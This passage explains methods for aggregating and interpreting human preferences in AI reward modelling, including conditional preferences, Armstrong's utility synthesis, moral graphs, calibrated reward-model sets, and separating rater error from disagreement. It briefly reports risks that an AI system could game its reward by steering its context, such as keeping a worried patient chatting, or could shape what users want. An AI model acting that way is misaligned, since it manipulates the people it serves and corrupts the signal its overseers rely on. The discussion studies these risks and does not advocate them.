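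Chua and colleagues also found that keeping only one winner per prompt made the answers in position A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C. Yet raters accepted B's answers slightly more often overall. The size of A's lead also depends on how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had a tie for first place.

The evidence about individuals is stronger. In 225 of 321 cases, or 70 per cent, a person accepted more than one of the three answers to a prompt. A forced choice would have recorded one winner and made the other acceptable answers look rejected. The sample is too small to show how common this is among Malaysians in general, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge. The method required three yes-or-no judgments per prompt instead of one choice, plus time to write explanations. It also lost some information, since a person who accepts two answers doesn't say which she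 prefers.

### Conditional wishes

Some disagreements shrink once people can say when their preferences apply. In the earlier example about assisted dying, one rater wanted the arguments on both sides, another wanted a direct answer, and a third wanted no discussion at all. They might all accept an assistant that gives both sides by default, offers a direct answer only if asked, and drops the subject when the user wants to.

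A conditional preference network is one way to record preferences that depend on the situation. For each feature of an answer, it lists which version a person prefers and under what conditions. The entry for directness might be "a direct answer if the user asked for one, otherwise both sides". The developer can then combine people's preferences separately for each condition, using any voting rule or welfare function.

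The main drawback is the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 possible situations, and few raters could judge them all. Raters have less to judge because the network is built on the assumption that most features depend on only a few conditions. The network also leaves some pairs of answers unranked, because it may record that a person likes both directness and brevity but not which she would give up first.

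Some conditions concern the past. For example, a person may want the assistant to keep a promise it made an hour ago. A reward function that scores each step separately can't express this preference unless the description of the current step includes the promise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each value and weighting the models differently depending on the context. They warn that a system might then try to influence which context it is in. For example, if "casual conversation" had lower standards than "medical advice", the system could get more reward by keeping a worried patient chatting.

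### Partial preferences and preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences. A man who watches celebrity gossip every evening may want to care less about it, but his viewing record will show only his interest in it.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way to include such wishes by turning one person's many incomplete and conflicting preferences into a utility function, which gives every situation a number. He starts from partial preferences, each comparing two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. He looks for them in people's thoughts as well as their actions because behaviour is ambiguous. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, he and a co-author showed in 2018 that favouring simple explanations isn't enough to distinguish some plausible accounts of a person's behaviour from the theory that she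 is trying to get what she doesn't want.

In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Ask short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind, and record each partial preference with a weight for its strength. Give less weight to answers about extreme or unfamiliar situations.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to new cases. A fear of being mugged might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
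3. Combine the person's preferences about her own preferences, and use the result to raise or lower the weights of the others.
4. Combine the reweighted preferences into one utility function.

A weak wish to be different, such as a vague hope of becoming more conventional, doesn't have to outweigh a strong desire, such as love for an unsuitable person. Armstrong also wants to separate what people value from their mistaken beliefs. If a woman wants to date someone because she expects it to make her happy and respected, the method records happiness and respect as her preferences. An AI system acting on them would steer her away from the relationship if her expectations were wrong, and she might resent that.

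Preferences about preferences can also refer to themselves. "I want my values to be simple" is a simple value, so it would keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong prevents this by ordering preferences so that each can change only the weights of those below it. He has no general solution for preferences that refer to one another in a circle.

### Why adding normalised utilities fails

Armstrong first tried to combine partial preferences by adding them up. He turned each one into a normalised utility function that gives the better option ½, the worse option −½ and every other option 0. He then found an example that showed why this doesn't work. In it, a person has five partial preferences, each with weight 1: A over B, A over C, B over C, B over D, and B over E.

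| Option | Sum of normalised utilities | Armstrong's later method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

Under addition, A and B tie, although the only direct comparison between them favours A. B draws level because the person prefers it to D and E, which she never compared with A. If she also prefers B to a sixth option, B moves ahead of A. Near-copies cause a similar problem under Borda's rule.

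The gap between A and C is also wrong. Adding only the preferences for A over B and B over C produces a gap of 1 between A and C. Including the preference for A over C doubles that gap, although the other two preferences already implied that A is preferred to C.

His later method treats each weight as the distance that should separate two options. It chooses the utility function $U$ that minimises

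$$\sum_i w_i\Big(w_i - \big(U(\text{better}_i) - U(\text{worse}_i)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of partial preference $i$. Only the distances matter, so the table sets B at 0. Going from A to C by way of B should cover a distance of 2, while the direct comparison says 1, and the method settles on 1.33. A stays ahead of B, and a preference for B over a sixth option no longer changes that.

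The method puts C above D and E, although the person never compared C with either, because it treats every weight of 1 as the same distance. It also uses one number both for how much better an option is and for how much the person cares about getting the order right. Armstrong thinks these usually go together in people.

Extending preferences to new cases is harder than adding them up. One reader objected that he valued happy experiences but didn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet solve such problems. The PRISM analysis also found that people's stated priorities are weak evidence about which particular answers they prefer, so a developer can't easily check that the weights are right.

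### Values as reasons: the moral graph

A developer can learn more from Dan's reason for rejecting the fasting plan than from his choice, because the reason also applies to answers he hasn't seen. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) sets out a method for collecting and combining such reasons. It defines a value as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy is a value, because opening hours are a practical matter.

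The method produces what they call a moral graph:

1. A chatbot asks a person what an assistant should consider when answering a difficult question. If she replies with a slogan, it asks about choices she has made and what she paid attention to.
2. The chatbot summarises her value on a card, which she can edit until it is right.
3. A language model writes a story about a person who moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants say whether the person became wiser.
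4. If most of them say yes, the graph gets a link from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation in which it applies.

One of the questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A person who starts from "pro-choice" might end with a card about helping the girl decide without pushing an agenda. Another, who starts from obedience to a religious leader, might end with a card about finding her someone with more life experience to talk to. One answer can do both, and Klingefjord and colleagues think many conflicts between slogans disappear in this way. When a conflict remains, they think people often agree on a third value that balances the other two.

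PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, ranks the values in each situation. A link from a highly ranked value counts for more than a link from a low-ranked one. Suppose participants judge value Y wiser than X, which links X to Y, and Z wiser than Y, which links Y to Z. Y and Z each receive one link, but Z scores higher because its link comes from a value that was itself judged wiser than another. With PageRank's usual settings, X scores 0.18, Y 0.34 and Z 0.47.

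PageRank is an aggregation function, since it turns people's judgments into a ranking. It breaks Arrow's independence condition, for instance, because links between other values can change the order of any two. Klingefjord and colleagues nevertheless present the graph as an alternative to aggregation, which they think favours average values over wise ones.

Five hundred Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation, tried the method. They could pick the abortion question, a question about a child who refused to do his homework, or one about the weapons used by rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Of the participants, 97 per cent ended up with a card. The finished graph had 85 distinct values and 100 links. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their value's final position was fair. In about 4 per cent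 of conflicts, there was too little agreement to recommend either value.

One result suggests that the method can find expertise. Among people who said they had considered or had an abortion, the most common card was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this card rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. The method did not use information about who had relevant experience. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one card on one question.

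The stories are a weak point because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like progress. Participants who said yes may have been responding partly to a persuasive story, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. A simple check would be to write stories in which the values change in the opposite direction and see whether people still favoured the same value.

When participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other questions, they approved of both kinds almost equally often, 38.2 and 38.3 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply to new situations. But the cards may instead have been too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework, which would weaken the paper's claim to record detailed, context-specific values.

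The typical participant took 15 minutes, much longer than it takes to choose between two answers. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the results, so they couldn't say whether users would prefer such a model.

### Keeping the spread of scores

A developer who can't afford interviews can still get more from ordinary comparisons by fitting more than one number to each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model gives answer $y$ both a mean score $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, which measures how widely its score varies. The predicted chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$ is

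$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(z)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The developer fits the model to the recorded choices in the same way as a Bradley–Terry model. Another version gives each answer a probability for every point on a fixed scale of scores.

The developer can use the spread to find answers that need a closer look, or to avoid answers that some people may strongly dislike. Suppose the fasting plan has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the walking plan has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Fasting has the higher mean, but walking ranks higher if the developer compares each distribution's 1st percentile, which is −3.45 for fasting and −0.16 for walking.

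Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the public dataset that mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. The share was 89 per cent when they trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent on the harmlessness data and 53 per cent on the mixture. A developer who didn't know that raters had followed two different instructions could therefore have noticed that the records were missing something. Choosing by the bottom 1 per cent of each answer's scores also made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

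Raters don't have to do any extra work, but the result is still far from a full record of their preferences. The formula treats the scores of different answers as independent, so it can show that opinion is divided about A and about B without showing that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. The spread can come from careless raters as well as from people who want different things.

### Reward models that split as people do

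In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep those connections by using several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that rank one answer above the other equals the share of people who prefer that answer.

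In the nine-person example, two reward models are enough. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 5/9, and the other ranks them B, C, A, with a weight of 4/9. The developer can train a language model on each, then show users several answers, let them pick the model that suits them, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight.

A large population doesn't require a large set. Suppose a developer could draw $k$ people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of $1/k$. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one answer to another, the expected squared error in that share is

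$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

With 25 people, the average squared error is at most 0.01, so some set of 25 reward functions must have an error no larger than that. This holds whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but they also show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt.

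They therefore build an approximate set step by step. They train one reward model on the raters' vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, adjust the weights and repeat. This requires several votes on each pair, and the developer must keep the vote split, not just the majority's choice.

They tested the method on four datasets, with up to eight reward models for each. The votes came from people in three datasets and from other reward models in the fourth. The benchmark was the lowest error possible for a single reward model that always picks a winner with certainty. On a pair where 63 per cent of people prefer one answer, the best such model predicts 100 per cent, and its squared error is $0.37^2$, or about 0.14. Sets of only two to four reward models beat this benchmark on new prompts, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

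The benchmark is fair for a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer. It is a less demanding test of prediction, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 63 per cent chance. The set has the advantage of offering several coherent ways to behave, whereas a single model can predict that people are divided but still has to follow one score.

The reward models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. If half a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Nobody in the first population likes B best, but half the second population does. A set of reward models that copies either population is therefore perfectly calibrated for both. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers who want to represent people's favourites need richer records,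 such as full rankings or the best of several answers.

They also warn that matching the split isn't always desirable. On a very sensitive question, giving a neutral answer may be better than taking each side as often as the public does.

### The case against aiming at preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat preferences as the thing to get right, which is the assumption behind all these records. In their account, a person forms a preference by judging the options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, and weighing these standards against one another where she can. Someone who prefers a blunt review of her business plan may want a gentle reply when she is grieving, so a reward model that learned to favour bluntness from the first case will fail in the second.

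They also argue that preferences change, and not always for the better. People adjust their wishes to poor conditions or develop addictions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy people's wishes by shaping what they want, and that a measure of satisfied preferences will not reveal this. Some preferences are also wrong to satisfy, such as a wish to humiliate a colleague.

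Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning AI systems with standards for their roles, such as what a good assistant or tutor would do. The people affected should negotiate these standards. A good assistant would help with the business plan and decline to help with the humiliation, whatever its user preferred.

Fuller records address part of this criticism. Conditions can distinguish the business plan from the bereavement, ranges can leave incomparable options unranked, and values cards can record some of the reasoning behind a choice. None of them prevents a system from changing what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

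The best reply is that the standards also come from people, who may disagree about them. Ruth and Dan, for example, may disagree about whether a good assistant should ever describe a fasting plan. The proposal changes what developers ask people, but their views on the standards are also signals, and developers still need an aggregation function to combine them.

Negotiating a standard has an advantage over voting when it works, because people can keep revising the standard until each of them can accept it. But millions of users can't all take part, and some groups will never agree. Somebody then has to choose representatives and a fallback rule, which raises the same questions about weights and voting again.

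Taking preferences into account also protects people from other people's ideas of what is good for them. A user who can't explain why she dislikes an answer still has some claim to a different one. If developers considered only the reasons people give, people who argue well would gain influence over people who don't.

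## Whether error can be told apart from real disagreement

Weighting by accuracy suits raters who make mistakes, and voting suits raters who want different things, but the same labels can come from either.

### One set of labels, two explanations

Suppose four raters compare pairs of answers to eight questions. In each pair, one answer gives an opinion and the other sets out both sides. Three raters always choose the answer that sets out both sides, but the fourth, Lena, does not.

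| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Medicine | Politics | Medicine | Medicine | Politics | Politics | Medicine | Politics |
| Three raters | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Lena | Opinion | Both | Opinion | Opinion | Both | Both | Opinion | Both |

Lena may have clicked at random without reading, or she may have read everything carefully and want a direct opinion about medicine and both sides about politics. Random clicking would produce this exact row with a probability of 1/256. Careful answering would produce it with the same probability if the developer initially considers all 256 possible sets of wishes about the eight questions equally likely. The split between medicine and politics makes real wishes look more likely only to someone who already expects wishes to depend on the subject.

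A method that estimates raters' accuracy from their agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, treats error and real disagreement alike. Lena matches the consensus on four of the eight questions, so her estimated accuracy is 50 per cent and her log-odds weight is 0. If she also wanted opinions on two of the political questions, her estimated accuracy would fall to 25 per cent and her weight to −1.10, so her votes for a direct opinion would count as evidence against giving one.

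Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested methods of this kind on real raters. They used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified "spammers", people who answered carelessly or dishonestly. There were 19 among 123 raters of harmful language and 40 among 207 crowdworkers surveyed about their work. The researchers scored every rater in three ways, including a statistical estimate of competence and average agreement with the others, then removed the lowest scorers.

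On the harmful-language data, two of the three methods identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody, but only while they removed few people. On the survey, none of the methods did better, however many people they removed. Once a method removed more than about 5 per cent of raters, the average label moved further from the honest raters' average. Since 15 to 19 per cent of the raters were spammers, a developer who stops at 5 per cent leaves most of the spammers in the data.

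Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who always clicks "No" will often agree with the majority if "No" is the usual answer, while an honest dissenter won't. The methods therefore often removed the dissenters.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

More labels would not remove the ambiguity in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is then

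$$\pi = p(R).$$

Suppose a developer knows $\pi$ perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Any reward function at all still fits, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. Three absurd explanations are always available:

- She wants nothing, and behaves this way regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
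- She wants the opposite of what she does at every moment, and always fails.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that all three absurd explanations are close to the minimum length, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate. They argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer.

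Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even separate a sensible explanation from its reverse. In Jeon and colleagues' formula for human choices, reversing the sign of both the rewards and the rationality coefficient $b$ leaves every probability unchanged. For example, a person chooses A over B 88 per cent of the time if A is worth 1 more than B and $b$ is 2, or if A is worth 1 less and $b$ is −2.

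Asking Lena what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, since her reply is more behaviour to interpret. Yet people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because the assumptions determine what counts as a mistake.

### Mild assumptions and strong ones

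Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would distinguish the two explanations, but only if we assume that she uses what she knows to get what she wants.

That assumption is mild, in the sense that hardly anyone would reject it and it leaves open what Alice wants. Others are about as mild for someone comparing answers:

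- People choose what they want more often than what they don't, so $b$ is positive.
- They don't care which answer is on the left of the screen.
- Someone who misread an answer would want to correct her choice.

Standard practice with the Bradley–Terry model implies a much stronger assumption, that all raters share one preference. The statistical model in *NUTMEG* (2025) falls in between. It estimates each rater's competence but allows different groups to have different correct labels. In tests on synthetic and real data, it recovered the groups' separate labels and reduced the influence of spam. Such a model could score Lena's answers as accurate if she belonged to a group that wanted opinions about medicine, but there would be little basis for this if she were the only one in her group who wanted them.

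### Asking the same person twice

With the mild assumptions in place, a developer can compare Lena with herself instead of with the majority. Suppose she has a settled wish about each question but slips with probability $\epsilon$, independently each time. If she answers the same question twice, her answers match with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2.$$

Repeating questions can help separate error from real disagreement, because a rater's consistency doesn't depend on whether anyone agrees with her. If a rater has settled preferences but picks the wrong one of two options 5 per cent of the time, she will answer a repeated question the same way with a probability of 90.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a rater who clicks at random. Over eight repeated questions, the probability of giving the same answer at least seven times is 83 per cent for the first rater and 3.5 per cent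 for the random clicker.

Changes in disagreement over time can also help tell error from real disagreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), raters labelled the sentiment of political language in Setswana. The labels they confused most were always "negative" and "neutral", which the researchers attribute to indirect criticism that falls between the two. In later batches, confusion rose across every pair of labels, which the researchers took as a sign that raters had begun to label without much thought.

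People can also change their minds between the first answer and the second. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 choices over about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

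Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. These percentages are shares of answers rather than of people, so somebody who chose patient A eight times out of ten would have changed 20 per cent of her answers.

People changed their answers more often when the choice was hard for them, and Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes were more than random noise. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same pattern for someone whose preferences never change. She picks the lower-scoring of two patients 6 per cent of the time if their scores differ by 2.75 and 20 per cent of the time if they differ by 1.39, so her answers also change more often when the scores are closer.

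A second measure is better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Independent errors would not cause this decline.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on both measures. This put 147 people in the more stable half both times and 153 in the less stable half both times. (The size of the second group reflects where the researchers drew the line, so it doesn't mean that 153 people changed their moral views.) Models trained on the less stable people predicted their choices worse:

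- When each person had her own neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one.
- When one language model learned from everybody's choices, the gap was 5 points, but this model did worse than the personal ones for every group.
- In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group rose significantly with the number of choices since training.

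Independent noise would make predictions worse by about the same amount at any time, so the rising errors again suggest change, but they don't show that the change was worth following. Many of the steadier participants came to rely more on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or got tired and stopped reading the rest. A developer should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

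The participants were also laypeople deciding imaginary cases over days. Doctors might be steadier, and views might shift more over years.

### Four kinds of response

Some raters may have no preference to express consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response. The table gives an example of each from PRISM, with the scores one person gave the same answer on different occasions.

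| Kind of response | What it means | Answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The task went wrong, for instance because she misread it | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
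| Genuine preference | She has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

One approach is to exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix tasks that cause artifacts. Only genuine preferences would go to a vote or to a method that represents several views.

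Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency, based on decades of survey research and psychology.

People can respond differently to the same item at different times. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

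Rewording a question can change a person's answer. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent death rate. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

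Earlier experiments showed that presenting the same options in a different order affects choices. A rater whose choice depends on the order may be taking the first answer that seems good enough.

Asking people different questions about the same value can help tell error apart from real disagreement. Someone who cares about privacy should show it in more than one answer. Survey researchers have found that non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no real opinion, don't correlate with related attitudes.

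The evidence that ratings are unstable is stronger than the evidence for the four categories. All 44 PRISM cases involve the same behaviour, a changed score. The researchers sorted them into the categories mainly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They acknowledge that this is interpretation, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the classification depends on a normative assumption. The counts also don't measure how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

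Some of the instability may have causes other than error. PRISM participants scored answers side by side, so the same greeting might score 10 next to a better one and 100 next to a worse one. In one of the "equivalent" pairs in PluriHarms, the first question is about which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and the second is about where its chief executive went to college. A rater who is more wary of questions about one person could score these differently without being inconsistent.

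Ghafouri and colleagues also tested removing the most inconsistent raters. This changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. The more consistent half of the raters had given harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the combined judgment stricter.

The stricter judgment isn't necessarily more accurate. A rater who scores everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the spammers who stood out behaved much like this. The less consistent raters may also have held more permissive views, in which case filtering them out removed those views along with the noise. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is some reassurance that the filter doesn't disproportionately remove a particular group. It is still unknown whether the filter leads to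 better reward models.

### What the checks can detect

A developer can repeat and reword questions, and also check whether people later act on their answers. For example, if Lena says she wants direct opinions about medicine, the developer could let her choose a month later between an assistant that gives them and one that doesn't.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
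| Repeating a question on another day, with the sides swapped | Random clicks, slips, a habit of choosing the left answer, changes of mind | People who remember their first answer, or give everything the same score |
| Rewording a question | Reactions to wording instead of content | A bias that affects both versions |
| Comparing answers with later choices | Answers that don't carry over to what people do | Habits that affect both, and wishes that the system itself has changed |

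None of these checks can distinguish a stable error from a stable preference. One rater may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both raters will pass every check, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of values even though they are answering different questions. A rater who wrongly believes that longer answers are more accurate will also pass, choosing them every time, in any wording, and still picking the wordier assistant a month later.

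*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the rater and the relationship between raters. In its case study, disagreement came largely from stable differences between people, which the researchers interpret as real variation in how people understood the material. The stability is good evidence against random noise, but a lasting misunderstanding would also produce stable differences.

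### An experiment for a particular task

To find out which disagreements are errors, a developer has to change what raters know and see whether their answers change. An experiment could work like this:

1. Choose questions on which raters disagree. Ask each rater every question again on another day with the sides swapped, and once more in different words. Set aside disagreements that don't last.
2. Give a random half of the raters the relevant facts and a clear explanation of the instructions, in a text that people on both sides have approved. Give the other half an irrelevant text of the same length. Don't tell anyone what the majority chose. Then ask everyone again.
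3. Show raters the remaining disagreements with each side's reasons. Ask whether their own answer was a mistake, whether both answers are acceptable, or whether they still disagree.
4. Some weeks later, let them choose between assistants that behave in the ways they disagreed about.

If informed raters converge and the others don't, the disagreement was mostly error, and weighting by accuracy is appropriate. If Lena still wants direct opinions about medicine after all four steps, the developer should count her answer as a vote. The developer can also check the original labels to see whose weights an agreement-based method would have reduced. If those people's final answers match their first ones, the method would have removed their views.

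*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, shows that a version of the third step is practical. Raters reviewed their own disagreements and could correct errors or accept another label as equally right. Before the review, they gave identical answers for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the type of label. Afterwards, they no longer disagreed on at least 72 per cent of comments for every type. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that raters recognised the other reading as valid but still disagreed with it. The review had no control group, so some of the change may have come from raters giving way to avoid an argument.

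Even the full experiment must also assume that an informed and considered answer is the one that should count. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, not in calm reflection. They argue that any definition of a person's ideal preferences must include her preferences about which of her wishes should take priority. The developer should therefore ask raters before the experiment which answer they would want counted if theirs changed.

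## Whether accurate people should count for more, and who may change the rule

Suppose a company has learned how accurately each rater reports her own wishes by repeating and rewording its questions. It still has to decide whether to give the more accurate raters more weight.

The argument for giving accurate raters more weight is that it helps everyone, including careless raters, because a model can give people what they want only if the company knows what that is.

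The argument for an equal say is that people are owed a say in decisions that affect them, and a decision affects a hasty rater as much as a careful one. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the procedural justification for having AI systems follow society's views. Baum finds a tension between this and another justification, that crowds reach better results than individuals. Calling a result better requires a standard. If the standard is the crowd's own view, the argument is circular, and if someone else supplies it, the crowd no longer has the final say.

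An accuracy score also requires a standard. Pharmacology is the standard for questions about drug interactions, but the standard for how cautious an assistant should be about medicine can only be somebody's opinion, so the score may count minority values as errors.

A score can also reflect people's circumstances. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes a hypothetical assistant that learns from the reviewers of a large conference. One reviewer writes 800 words and another 400. The first may be more thorough, or may be a professor with little teaching, while the second works 60 hours a week and writes reviews at midnight. A score based on detail would give more influence to reviewers with more free time.

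Whether accurate people should count for more depends largely on what they are accurate about. A rater who knows more pharmacology, or who predicts customers' choices better (as in Hao and Duan's online mechanism), has information that others lack, and everyone gains if that information counts for more. A rater who reports her own wishes precisely has better information only about herself, which is a reason to measure other people's wishes better but not to give hers more weight.

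Some wishes don't need a shared decision. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Stanford separates wishes about one's own affairs, such as which papers to review, from wishes about other people's, such as making junior reviewers take the tedious papers. An assistant can let each reviewer choose her own papers. The dispute over weights matters when one result applies to everyone.

### Equal totals, with accuracy inside each person

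One compromise is to use accuracy to weight each person's signals against one another, then give every person the same total. If $\sigma_{ik}^2$ is the variance of signal $k$ from person $i$, and there are $n$ people, the weights are

$$w_{ik} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1/\sigma_{ik}^2}{\sum_l 1/\sigma_{il}^2}.$$

Suppose Nadia and Omar share an assistant, and the company wants the length of each answer to be the average of the lengths they would like. Each states a length and also reveals one by where they stop reading. The variances of Nadia's two signals are 500 and 2,000. Omar is using his third language, and his variances are four times as large. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in words.

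| Weights | Both want 200 words | Nadia wants 100, Omar wants 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Every signal equal | 28 | 28 |
| All signals by accuracy | 18 | 63 |
| By accuracy within each person, equal totals | 22 | 22 |

Weighting all four signals by accuracy is best if Nadia and Omar want the same length. But it gives Nadia 80 per cent of the weight, so when they want 100 and 300 words, the result centres on 140 instead of 200. The compromise has an error about 4 words larger when they want the same length, and about 40 words smaller when they want 100 and 300. The compromise does better whenever the lengths they want differ by more than about 45 words.

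On questions of fact, the compromise protects nothing of value. When each person gives one signal, it amounts to a simple majority vote, which more than doubled the error rate in the earlier example with one strong rater and two weak ones.

Giving each person an equal share also works badly when one person's signals contain almost no information. If Omar's two signals together had a typical error of 200 words, an equal share for him would leave the result about 100 words out, no better than if the company almost ignored him. The company should then ask Omar again. Twenty-five independent answers of that quality would cut his error to 40 words and bring the result's error back to the 22 words in the table. This costs more, and Stanford acknowledges the same about a similar proposal to collect a minimum amount of data from every group.

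Equal totals don't reflect what people have at stake, either. The poorer students who needed information about grants would still have lost to a larger group that hardly cared.

### Weights set by the amount of data

Some weights are set without anyone choosing them. For example, a company that trains on every rating it receives weights each person by the number of ratings they give.

Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 users compare a cheerful answer with a plain one 50 times a month, and the other 90 make the comparison once. The ten choose the cheerful answer 80 per cent of the time, and the others choose it 30 per cent of the time. The ten supply 85 per cent of the data, so the cheerful style wins 72 per cent of the comparisons. If each person counted equally, it would win 35 per cent.

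Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to use vulgar language. Baum compares its training to voting early and often, and thinks one vote per person might have worked better. A company that tries this has to know which accounts belong to the same person, because otherwise someone with ten accounts would get ten votes.

In Stanford's conference example, the people who write the most reviews tend to be senior, work at leading institutions and be native English speakers. Counting each review equally gives a more stable estimate but favours these people. Counting each reviewer equally removes that bias but adds noise, because the company then relies heavily on people who have written very little.

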